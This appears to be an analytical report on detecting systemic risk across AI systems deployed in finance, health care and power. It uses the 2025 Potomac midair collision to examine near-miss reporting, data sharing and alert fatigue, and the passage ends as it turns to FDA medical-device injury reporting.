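# Detecting systemic risk early across AI systems deployed in critical sectors

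## What it means to observe many AI systems at once

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify patients who may be getting worse, banks use it to spot fraud, and electricity companies use it to find equipment that is about to fail. The organisation that builds or supplies an AI system is its provider, and the one that uses it in its own operations is the deployer. Field-level monitoring means watching many deployed AI systems together, across organisations, to catch a fault that is building up in many places before it does damage. This is useful mainly because many deployers depend on the same few models and suppliers. A fault in one model or supplier can affect every deployer that depends on it, while each deployer sees only the problems in its own operations.

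### How far AI has entered critical sectors

The best figures come from UK finance, where regulators have now surveyed firms four times, most recently for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms answered and 86% of them used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. The regulators warn against reading this as a clean trend, because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over several steps, but only 2% had given an agent broad autonomy. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material to their business,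 up from 35% two years earlier. A month after the survey, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that advances in AI were tying the financial system more closely together "through common technologies and providers".

In health care, the measured rate of AI adoption depends heavily on what one counts. ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the US health department, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024. This software classifies patients or gives each one a risk score. The market research firm Eliciting Insights polled executives at 120 US health systems in 2026 and found that 75% of the systems had at least one AI application, up from 59% the year before, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026).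 More than 80% of the doctors who responded to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used AI at work, mostly for documentation and summaries. But only 27.6% of US health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early autumn 2026, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to the Census Bureau figures behind Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. This figure is probably so much lower because it counts a small practice and a hospital chain equally.

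The evidence for the power sector is thinner and comes from consultancies and market analysts. Deloitte found that 35% to 52% of the utilities it surveyed had deployed AI for infrastructure maintenance, depending on the task. S&P Global (2026) found wide adoption among utilities and oil and gas companies, which had not always planned or managed it well. The stakes are higher here than in most of finance. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study of AI in US critical infrastructure, point out that a model failing at a bank may mean a needless fraud alert, while a failing control system at a utility can cut off electricity or water. They add that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, since AI needs power, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable the AI tools that people in other sectors were relying on to cope with it.

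### Systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that failures spread or coincide across many organisations, so that one or more sectors stop working properly. Economists developed the idea for banks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes one of the most cited definitions from finance, which distinguishes "breakdowns in an entire system" from breakdowns in its individual parts.

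Failures can spread from one organisation to another, or happen together without spreading. In a bank run, one bank's failure frightens the depositors of the next, and an observer can trace the failures from bank to bank. In a correlated failure, systems fail together because they share a model, data, a supplier or a design. No failure passes from one organisation to another for an observer to trace, so somebody has to compare organisations to notice that their systems are failing together.

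Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations depend on one model, and its faults reach all of them | A biased language model distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time |
| Several models | Different models fail together because they resemble each other | Financial firms' models, having learned from similar data, all react the same way to a market shock and make it worse |
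| Model and platform | A large platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces | Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced intimate images of people without their consent, at scale |
| Model and institution | An institution builds a model into its decisions, and the model's faults become routine | Predictive policing software carries old biases into decisions about where to send officers |

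One case can fall under more than one level. For example, a bank that buys its credit model from a supplier with many other customers has both the first and last problems.

Hacker and colleagues also argue that EU law defines systemic risk too narrowly. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which the Act measures against the most advanced models, and it has to have a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). Hacker and colleagues object that older and smaller models can do widespread damage too. A model could even drop out of the category when better ones appear, although its use had not changed. They accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to put duties only on some models,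 such as sparing small firms, but they argue that such a cut-off is a choice about whom to regulate and should not be treated as a definition of the risk.

The objection is serious for hospitals. A patient-scoring tool is not a general-purpose model, so it falls outside the definition no matter how many hospitals rely on it. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems may still cover it.

### Observability, with two hospitals

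Observability is how well outsiders can work out a system's internal condition from what they can measure. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the concept around 1960 in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. There is an exact test of observability for simple systems.

Suppose two hospitals use the same patient-scoring tool. Let x₁ be the number of patients the tool misses in a week at the first hospital, minus that hospital's normal number, and let x₂ be the same for the second. Suppose also that x₁ and x₂ are each multiplied by 1.1 every week, and that a health ministry sees only their sum, y = x₁ + x₂.

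If the first hospital instead starts at +10 and the second at −10, they reach +11 and −11 after one week and about +26 and −26 after ten. The first hospital is getting steadily worse and the second steadily better, but the ministry's reading is zero every week. Waiting longer or measuring the sum more precisely does not help.

The general test asks what the measurement reveals now, one step later, and so on, for as many steps as there are hidden quantities. Write A for the rule by which the hidden quantities change and C for the way the measurement combines them. With two hidden quantities, the observability matrix O stacks C on top of CA:

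```
A = [ 1.1   0  ]        C = [ 1   1 ]
    [  0   1.1 ]

O = [ C  ]  =  [  1    1  ]
    [ CA ]     [ 1.1  1.1 ]
```

The system is observable if the rank of O, the number of rows that carry independent information, equals the number of hidden quantities. Here there are two hidden quantities, but the second row is 1.1 times the first, so the rank is 1 and the system is not observable.

If the hospitals changed at different rates, both numbers could be recovered. With rates of 1.1 and 0.9, the second row becomes (1.1, 0.9), the rank rises to 2, and the sum moves from 0 to 2 in the first week (11 minus 9), which is enough to work out each number. In practice the rates have to differ by a fair amount, because recovering x₁ involves dividing by the difference between them. If that difference is 0.01, an error of one patient in a reading becomes an error of a hundred in the estimate. The parts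 are therefore hardest to recover from a total when they behave alike, which is roughly what one should expect of organisations that run the same model on similar cases. Engineers meet a related obstacle in networks with interchangeable parts, and *Observability of Nonlinear Complex Networks in the Presence of Symmetries* (2013) gives an algorithm for choosing the sensors that such a network needs.

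A sector average is the same kind of sum, divided by the number of organisations. It shows a decline that affects everyone. If both hospitals had started at +10, for example, the ministry would have seen its reading climb from 20. But the average hides a decline in one group, such as the customers of one supplier, when an improvement elsewhere offsets it. In the hospital example, the ministry can solve this by also measuring the first hospital on its own and subtracting to get the second. For a whole sector, the figures would have to be broken down by supplier and model version, which requires someone to know which ones each organisation uses.

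Nobody can measure every part of a large system. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) described finding the smallest set of sensors that reveals such a system's full state as an outstanding challenge. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) addresses the more modest problem of choosing measurements that suffice to reconstruct a few chosen quantities. A health regulator, for example, might settle for estimating how many hospitals, per supplier, have a tool that misses more patients than it did a year ago. The mathematics still requires a known rule A, and nobody has one for a hospital sector or a financial system. Without it, regulators can use the mathematics to identify a bad choice of measurements but not to confirm that a choice is good.

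### Events, rates and indicators

Much of what outsiders learn about AI systems comes from records of events. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, such as when a scoring tool fails to flag a patient, nobody else notices, and the patient dies. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a nurse catches what the tool overlooked.

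Definitions of an AI incident vary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares those in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes "near harm" events, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts only events that led to harm. Laws also differ in what they count. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI, although mature high-risk industries treat them as a formal part of detection. They also leave open whether a single fault that does harm across many separate deployments counts as one incident or many. This choice affects the totals more as more organisations share a model.

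An incident count means little without the system's exposure, which is how much it runs, measured in units such as miles driven, patients scored or transactions handled. Suppose one tool has 40 incidents over 2 million patients and another has 10 over 100,000. The second tool has fewer incidents, but its rate is five times as high, at 100 per million patients compared with 20.

Passive reporting relies on people to notice and report events. It costs little but misses failures that nobody recognises. Active surveillance searches routine records for signs of harm, for example by checking each month's admissions for patients who deteriorated without being flagged. It requires access to the records and a definition of harm precise enough to search for. To measure how much either method misses, investigators need to check it against ground truth, an independent and more complete record.

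Lagging indicators, such as deaths, injuries and outages, change only after harm occurs, while leading indicators change before it. Leading indicators can include near misses, the share of cases in which staff overrule the tool, and drift, which is a gradual change in a model's inputs, surroundings or performance after deployment. For example, a model's scores may slowly lose accuracy after a hospital buys new laboratory equipment. An early-warning signal is a more specialised leading indicator, a statistical change in a system's fluctuations that may precede a sudden shift. Early detection depends on leading indicators, but they are ambiguous. If nurses overrule the tool more often, the tool may be getting worse, or the nurses may have become more careful. Telling which requires a comparison with later outcomes.

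### Who can see what

The deployer is closest to an AI system's consequences. A hospital knows which patients a tool flagged and can find out what happened to them, but it knows much less about the tool itself. In the UK finance survey, Wraight reports, 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Only around half of the firms in the full survey reported ongoing monitoring, according to DIGIT. Among US hospitals with predictive AI, 79% evaluated or monitored it after deployment in 2024, Healthcare Dive reported, though ASTP found that fewer did so for all or most of their models. Hospitals also do not ordinarily see one another's results.

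A provider that runs a model on its own computers can monitor traffic from all its customers in one place. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated checks on this traffic. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flagged, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for failures that the real-time checks missed. However, an answer that looks normal in a log can still lead to the wrong treatment, and the evidence of that would be in the hospital's records. Automated checks can also miss problems in the provider's own service. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, which found that people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents.

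A regulator can compare organisations and providers with one another, but it relies mostly on what firms have to report and what becomes public. Firms don't have to report near misses where the definition of an incident requires actual harm. The regulator can also survey firms, but their answers are self-reported and the surveys are infrequent. The last three UK finance surveys date from 2022, 2024 and 2026, which is often enough to show growing dependence on outside suppliers but far too infrequent to catch a fault that builds up over weeks.

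Sidhu and colleagues note that some incidents have effects so diffuse that detecting them depends entirely on reports from the people affected. But people can report an AI failure only if they know that an AI was involved. In a Pew Research Center survey of US adults published in August 2026, 72% called it extremely or very important that a health care provider tell them when it uses AI in their care (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Nearly half did not know whether a provider had used AI in their care (Mukherjee, 2026, *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use*). A patient who doesn't know this can still complain about a missed diagnosis, but the hospital will probably record it as a doctor's mistake.

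## Aviation: near-miss reporting and the 2025 collision over Washington

Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. US aviation has had one since 1976 and has since added automatic analysis of flight recorders and radar tracks. Yet on 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, close to places where pilots, controllers and radar had recorded close encounters for years. Investigators later established what each monitoring system contained before the accident and who could see it, which makes this an unusually well-documented failure of field-level monitoring.

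### How US aviation looks for risk

Pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics can send confidential accounts of mistakes and dangerous situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsors the programme, but the reports go to the space agency NASA. The FAA regulates aviation, runs air traffic control and can suspend a pilot's licence, and few people would describe their own errors to an agency with that power. NASA has no such power, and federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports in enforcement. NASA's experts check the reports for urgent hazards, then its analysts remove identifying details and add the reports to a public database. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, explains the arrangement in its final report on the collision, *Midair Collision over the Potomac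 River* (2026). Some people want to copy the arrangement for AI.

In an ASRS report from April 2024, nine months before the collision, an airline pilot wrote that a collision warning had gone off on the approach to Washington because of a helicopter about 300 feet below. The pilot never saw the helicopter, and the controller had not mentioned it. The pilot suggested separating airplanes and helicopters better, perhaps by timing.

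Airlines have their own reporting scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews each report, and the airline cannot discipline anyone based on a report the committee has accepted. Controllers have a similar voluntary scheme, ATSAP, and must also file a report when aircraft lose the required separation. All these schemes are passive reporting.

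Airlines in the Flight Operations Quality Assurance (FOQA) programme routinely analyse data from their aircraft's recorders, so they can find events that nobody noticed. The data include warnings from TCAS, the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners. TCAS gives two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory, spoken as "Traffic, traffic", tells the pilots to look for another aircraft. A resolution advisory tells them to climb or descend.

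Since 2007, airlines and other members have pooled such data in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). The MITRE Corporation, a contractor, removes identifying details, combines the data and gives members summaries and dashboards. Membership grew from 42 organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, 45 of them airlines. ASIAS can draw on hundreds of thousands of reports, radar data from more than 120 million flights and recorder data from more than 32 million. It analyses patterns and does not evaluate individual events.

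The FAA and MITRE also built Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA), an automatic screening tool for active surveillance. It uses radar data to find every pair of airborne aircraft that come within 8.33 nautical miles (about 15.4 kilometres) of each other horizontally. For each pair, it repeatedly calculates an index from their current distance apart, how close they are projected to get and how fast they are closing. A lower index means a higher potential risk. When the index meets a set threshold, ARIA generates a preliminary report for FAA quality assurance staff to review.

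Radar and written reports complement each other. A pilot can explain in a report that a radio call was garbled or that nobody had mentioned the helicopter, which a radar track does not show. But written reports cannot give a reliable rate of close encounters, because nobody knows how many went unreported. Radar provides a much fuller count but does not show whether the pilots had seen each other.

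It is hard to show how many accidents this monitoring has prevented. The Washington collision was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The long period without a worse accident is consistent with effective monitoring, but aircraft, training and procedures also changed over those years. More direct evidence comes from Los Angeles, though it dates from after the collision. In February 2025 the FAA (2026) began using AI tools to look for other places with heavy mixed traffic of helicopters and airplanes. One was around Van Nuys Airport, whose traffic flies close to airplanes landing at Burbank. The FAA lowered the Van Nuys traffic pattern by 200 feet in a trial, saw fewer TCAS alerts among Burbank arrivals in preliminary data, and made the change permanent in January 2026.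 It did not say how large the reduction was. Fewer alerts are only a leading indicator, but they are the right one to watch because collisions are so rare.

### The collision

PSA Airlines flight 5342 was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport after dark when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1. The approach to runway 33 crossed the Potomac, and a helicopter path called Route 4 ran along the river's east bank. Helicopters there were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. At 200 feet, a helicopter directly over the bank would be about 75 feet below an airplane on a normal descent, and the gap would be smaller if the helicopter flew farther out over the water. An Army Black Hawk was flying south on the route.

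About 90 seconds before the collision, one controller was handling 12 aircraft, both airplanes and helicopters. Some 30 seconds earlier, he had told the helicopter crew about the airplane. The instructor pilot answered that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning the pilots would watch the airplane and keep clear of it themselves. The controller agreed. But five airplanes were approaching from the south in the darkness, and because of radio interference the crew had not heard that the one the controller meant was "circling", which would have been a clue to its path. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airplane. The crew did not hear the instruction because someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 64 people on the airplane and the three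 on the helicopter.

In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. It also includes the FAA's failure to review its routes and data regularly and to act on recommendations, and the heavy reliance on visual separation. The contributing factors include the lack of effective data sharing between the FAA, aircraft operators and others.

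### What the records contained

The first estimates of how often aircraft had come close to each other near the airport conflicted, according to Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. Price led a group that the NTSB formed to document what data had existed and who had used them. The main counts were these:

| Record | Events near the airport | Period | Average rate | Who had access |
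|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports | 85 close calls between airplanes and helicopters | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 17.9 a year | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports (ATSAP) | 26 such close calls | Jan 2011 to Aug 2023 | 2.1 a year | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 such close calls | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | 8.2 a year | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
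| ASRS reports | 33 such close calls | 1988 to 2024 | 0.9 a year | Public |
| Army near-miss reports | None | Oct 2019 to Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |
| TCAS resolution advisories in FOQA data | 78 caused by helicopters | 2021 to 2024 | 1.6 a month | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Radar, within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 encounters between airliners and helicopters | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 390 a month | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
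| Radar, within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | 85 of those 15,214 encounters | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 2.2 a month | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| ARIA preliminary reports | 874 | June 2022 to May 2025 | 24.3 a month | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |

Pilots filed 85 ASAP reports and radar showed 85 of the closest encounters, but the match is a coincidence. The reports cover a different period, and some may describe encounters that were not among the closest.

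The 15,214 encounters, about 390 a month, amount to 1.6% of the 944,179 airline operations at the airport in that period. Many were probably routine, with a helicopter crew flying a published route and keeping an airplane in sight. The 85 closest encounters amount to about one in 11,000 operations, or 26 a year. Pilots filed about 18 ASAP reports of close calls a year, which seems like almost nothing compared with all the encounters but respectable compared with the closest ones. The radar count is therefore usable as ground truth only after someone has decided how close is too close, and the FAA had no standard definition.

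The monitoring broke down at four stages: collecting the data, sharing them, interpreting them and acting on them.

### Collecting: a warning system switched off at low altitude

The rate of TCAS resolution advisories gave little reason to single out Washington among US airports. From February 2020 to February 2025, there were 13.9 advisories per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with a national average of 21.7, and Washington ranked 114th of 257 airports.

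But TCAS does not give resolution advisories to a descending airplane below 900 feet, a limit chosen by its designers to avoid needless alerts during normal flying near airports. Route 4 was at 200 feet or lower, so airplanes passing over it just before landing were too low to receive these advisories, and the danger there could not be detected from them. ASIAS had identified some risk farther away, near bridges north and south of the airport where airplanes were higher. TCAS still gives traffic advisories at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to save them for FOQA.

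The Army collected even less. Defence department policy required it to have a programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data for safety, but it had none because nobody had funded it. FAA radar data later showed that 260 of the 523 flights on the part of Route 4 that included the collision site had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Army safety officers had not known about these breaches. Pilots in the brigade responsible for these flights had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the accident.

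The FAA's measure of exposure was also wrong for a time, because it undercounted the Washington tower's traffic. In 2016 the FAA stopped crediting the tower with aircraft that a nearby radar facility had handled first, although the tower's controllers handled them too. The tower's manager later wrote that this had cut its count of helicopters flying under visual flight rules by 70%, with no change in actual traffic. The FAA downgraded the tower in 2018, which affected pay. According to a former operations manager, experienced controllers then left for better-paid facilities. The FAA apparently corrected the helicopter count later, but traffic was still too low under its formula to restore the tower's grade.

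A former quality control specialist at the tower told the NTSB that aircraft often came closer together than the rules allowed, and that most of these events went unreported. She said managers discouraged reporting because it made the tower "look bad".

### Sharing: operators who never learned of their own near misses

PSA Airlines reviewed its pilots' reports and the TCAS data in ASIAS every month, but ASIAS took three to six months to make new data available. The airline could not see the radar-based counts and found no heightened risk of collision with helicopters. The Army was not a member of ASIAS and did not ask the FAA for data. The controllers' union had agreements to share reports with 35 airlines but none with a military operator.

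Helicopter crews often did not know that they had been part of a near miss. If a helicopter without TCAS comes too close to an airliner, only the airliner's crew gets a warning, and nobody had the job of telling the helicopter's crew. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the analysis that NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy submitted to Congress, describes one helicopter operator that changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had set off resolution advisories. This is a single case, but it suggests that simply notifying an operator can be enough to change its behaviour.

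Notifications have to be quick because the other aircraft becomes hard to identify later. Analysts at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 366 resolution advisories recorded near the airport between April 2023 and March 2025, and could confidently identify the aircraft that had caused the warning in only 123 cases. In 56 of those cases it was a helicopter, nearly always a police or medical one. Yet the military made 79% of the helicopter flights on nearby routes during a 13-month period that the FAA examined. One possible reason is that many military helicopters did not broadcast their identity and position. An airport safety office that worked only from the identified cases would have contacted mainly police and medical helicopter operators, and might have missed the military.

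Confidentiality was part of the problem. Even the NTSB received only summaries of the pilots' reports, and it needs the ASIAS board's approval to publish what it is given. There is a good reason for this protection, since airlines share sensitive data with ASIAS voluntarily, on the understanding that outsiders will not see it, and some might leave otherwise. But that is a much stronger reason to protect pilots' reports and flight-recorder data than radar data, because the FAA collects the radar tracks itself and publishing a count of close encounters would not make anyone less willing to admit an error.

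### Interpreting: 874 reports, none classed as a near midair collision

FAA reviewers classified none of the 874 ARIA reports as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. The FAA defines a near midair collision as an incident in which a collision was possible because two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, or in which a crew reports a collision hazard. Another FAA radar database, covering a longer period, recorded an average of 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet between helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 and airplanes using the airport. Given that rate, it seems unlikely that none of the 874 qualified.

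Homendy's explanation is that the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. The FAA sets no minimum distance under visual separation, so two aircraft could pass extremely close without anyone breaking one. The reviewers did not normally search for pilots' voluntary reports, which might have shown that a crew had been frightened. They also used their own judgment, and the regional safety manager acknowledged that they could differ in how likely they thought a collision was.

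Better detection would not have solved this problem. ARIA selected encounters by geometry, as its designers intended, but the reviewers then judged those encounters on a legal question instead. They would presumably have responded to more reports in the same way.

Analyzing the reports together might have helped, because a cluster of events in one place is informative even if each event is legal. But the FAA did not routinely combine its proximity data for analysis, and ASIAS, which had access to the data, did not actively monitor them. In 2022 the FAA introduced a review process meant to find such patterns, but it withdrew the process for revision after three months and had still not introduced it nationwide when the NTSB finished its report. Analysts also had no good way to compare Washington with other airports, because there was no standard measure of a close encounter.

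Every uneventful pass made visual separation look safer. Homendy applies the sociological term "normalization of deviance", a gradual drift from accepted standards that continues because nothing bad happens. Some helicopter pilots had come to ask for visual separation almost automatically. One Army instructor admitted he sometimes answered a controller's traffic call before he had seen the aircraft, if he knew it was far away. Controllers took such answers to mean the crew had identified the right airplane.

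### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less, or less carefully, to alerts after many have proved unnecessary. Controllers at Washington had a conflict alert, which sounds a tone and marks two aircraft on the radar display when any of three algorithms predicts or detects a conflict. The alert looks and sounds the same whichever algorithm set it off, so the controller has to work out how serious it is. Tower staff told investigators that they often received alerts for aircraft on diverging paths, and that an alert could continue after they had dealt with the problem.

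The best measurement dates from 2007, when Allendoerfer and colleagues examined 607 conflict alerts from 22 US air traffic facilities. Homendy cites their estimate that 81% to 87% were nuisance alerts. In other words, only about one alert in five to one in eight told the controller something useful. In the airspace around airports, controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts, and the researchers found no operational errors in those cases. When controllers did act, they had usually done so before the alert began. Ignoring an alert was therefore often reasonable, which is exactly why the habit is dangerous. (How false alarms multiply when the event itself is rare is a matter for the power grid, where the arithmetic is easier to see.)

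On the night of the collision, the tone was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in 30 minutes. One alert can last through several transmissions, so this does not mean there were 18 separate alerts. Radar replays showed five alerts in the final 18 minutes. The last one, for the airplane and the Black Hawk, began 26 seconds before the collision.

The controller contacted the helicopter about six seconds after the alert, when he had finished an exchange with another helicopter. He asked whether its crew had the airplane in sight and then told them to pass behind it. The rules instead called for an urgent warning to both crews with the position of the other aircraft and, if feasible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend. The NTSB attributed this mainly to his workload and his expectation that the helicopter would keep clear. Years of nuisance alerts may also have contributed,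 but we can't tell from one case.

Designers can reduce nuisance alerts by switching a warning off where it is often wrong, as they did with TCAS below 900 feet, but this leaves a gap in protection. In NTSB simulations, a newer collision-avoidance system with the limit lowered to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near midair collision by more than 90% in the circumstances of this accident. That result does not show whether pilots could tolerate the extra alerts on routine flights. The NTSB has asked the FAA to evaluate a lower limit and to make the controllers' alert show how severe a conflict is.

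### Acting: the controllers who had marked the spot

In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area as the 2025 accident. Controllers at the Washington tower then formed a working group on helicopters, which proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway and away from the approach to runway 33. Members told the NTSB that they raised the idea again in later years and never got a proper explanation of why the route was not moved. One recalled hearing that it had to stay for reasons of security or "continuity of government operations". The NTSB could not find any documents about the requests or the replies.

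In 2022 the group studied ARIA reports, identified three places with a higher risk of collision and made the more modest proposal of marking them as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. One was the crossing of Route 4 and the approach to runway 33, where the airplane and the Black Hawk collided less than three years later. The FAA's chart office declined the proposal because hotspots were a category for ground movements and did not fit the specification for this kind of chart.

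FAA rules also required a yearly review of the helicopter chart, but the agency could not show the NTSB any record of these reviews. An inspection team that visited the tower in June 2022 found 33 items out of compliance by its second day and stopped the inspection to help the staff fix them. One member of the team later raised concerns about the helicopter routes with the tower's manager. The NTSB concluded that the FAA had failed to see such inspection results as signs of a deeper problem with traffic volume.

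The working group's proposals are the best evidence that the danger could be recognized before the accident. Warnings are easy to find afterward, and any large airport probably has some alarming reports in its files, but these controllers identified the right place in advance, partly from the same ARIA reports that reviewers elsewhere in the FAA were closing one by one. They knew the traffic and were asking where a collision might happen, but they did not have the authority to change the chart.

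FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told the Senate in May 2026 that the problem was "not a lack of data" but a failure to turn data into action, according to AIN's *FAA Progresses on NTSB Recs in Midair Investigation, but Much To Do* (2026). He is right about Route 4, but his diagnosis is too generous in general, because no one examined data on the Army's altitudes and TCAS gave no resolution advisories at the height where the aircraft collided. At another airport without such a determined group of controllers, those gaps might have been decisive.

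### The remedies and how far they have got

The NTSB issued 50 new recommendations, three of them directly about monitoring. It recommended that the FAA write an objective definition of a close proximity encounter and keep a public database of such encounters and their locations. It also recommended that the FAA promptly tell the parties involved about near midair collisions and resolution advisories, while the data still exist and there is time to act. The third recommendation was for the transport department's inspector general to audit how the FAA's air traffic branch manages safety and shares data with outsiders.

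The definition matters most because, with a fixed distance, reviewers could no longer dismiss an encounter for being legal, and analysts could compare airports and years. But a fixed distance will capture many harmless encounters, as the 15,214 near Washington show, so the FAA would need several thresholds or an index like ARIA's. Publishing the results would let airlines, unions and local helicopter operators look for clusters the FAA missed.

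In May 2026 the FAA said it had fully addressed seven of the recommendations and expected to have fully addressed more than half by the end of 2027, The Air Current reported. Senator Tammy Duckworth pointed out at the May hearing that the NTSB, which decides whether a recommendation has been met, had signed off on only two actions. The FAA was also creating new ways to share data on near midair collisions, and it promised another update on all the recommendations by 31 May 2027. The inspector general planned to start the audit by September 2026.

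The FAA has been quicker to restrict the traffic itself. It removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from the charts in March 2025. A year later it suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes around busy airports nationwide, so controllers must now use radar to keep them a set distance apart. Bedford said data analysis had revealed a "structural reliance" on visual separation where it was not good enough. The same data could have supported that kind of finding before the accident.

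Congress may turn some of the monitoring proposals into law. The House's ALERT Act has one section on close proximity encounters and another on notification, according to the text published by the U.S. Congress. According to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*, the House passed the act 396 to 10 in April 2026, but the Senate had passed a different bill, the ROTOR Act, and the two chambers had not agreed on a common version by late July.

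Written rules can fail in practice. According to AIN's *Task Group* (2026), a National Academies committee found in November 2026 that Washington controllers had assigned no altitudes to helicopters during four days of operations. Pilots using the helicopter chart are told to expect an assigned altitude. The committee had noticed the same omission in recordings from the night of the collision and on an earlier visit. Radar shows how high a helicopter flew but not whether a controller assigned that altitude, so the committee had to observe the controllers' work to find the omission.

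### SMART, an AI system for planning traffic

The FAA now uses AI to plan traffic as well as to search for hotspots. Its Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories system (SMART) combines about 200 streams of data to identify likely congestion and help staff draw up scheduling recommendations. The FAA introduced it in the Washington area on 21 September 2026 and expanded it on 10 November to the airspace of all 22 US air route traffic control centres, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026). By then, the FAA said, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

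Those figures measure efficiency. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had not received any substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated the system before expanding it. They asked for the safety validation documents and supporting data, and for details of the safeguards that would keep air traffic control running if the software failed. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. The NTSB had heard something similar at the Washington tower. The lawmakers requested an answer by 30 November.

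Their letter also mentioned the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, which came three days after the expansion. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor. It attributed the stop to a telecommunications failure and said that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

That is a good reason to think SMART did not cause the ground stop, but a planning system can affect safety without being directly connected to the controllers' equipment. The NTSB listed the airport's arrival rate and the airlines' scheduling among the factors behind the Washington collision. Too many arrivals at once had strained the tower for years, and controllers sent some airplanes to runway 33 to make room. A planning tool that made such peaks even slightly worse could raise the risk of a collision while saving fuel.

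ARIA might detect the resulting close encounters, but its index doesn't record why the two aircraft were there. For seven weeks the FAA could compare the Washington area with regions that did not yet use SMART. Since 10 November all 22 centres have used it, so a fault that affected them equally would be hard to find by comparing centres. To trace such a fault, the FAA would need a record of which flights had followed SMART's recommendations, matched to radar data on what happened next.

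## Medical devices: injury reports for AI products

US medicine lacks the kind of record that the FAA would need for SMART. When software helps a doctor read a scan, the patient's file often does not show which product and version the doctor used. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relies heavily on passive reporting instead. But a doctor whose software has overlooked a tumour usually does not know that anything has gone wrong, unlike an airline pilot who hears a collision warning. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026).

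### Who has to report

The FDA keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. It receives more than two million a year about devices of all kinds, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. The main duties, from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, are these:

| Who learns of the event | What happened | Who must receive a report | Deadline |
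|---|---|---|---|
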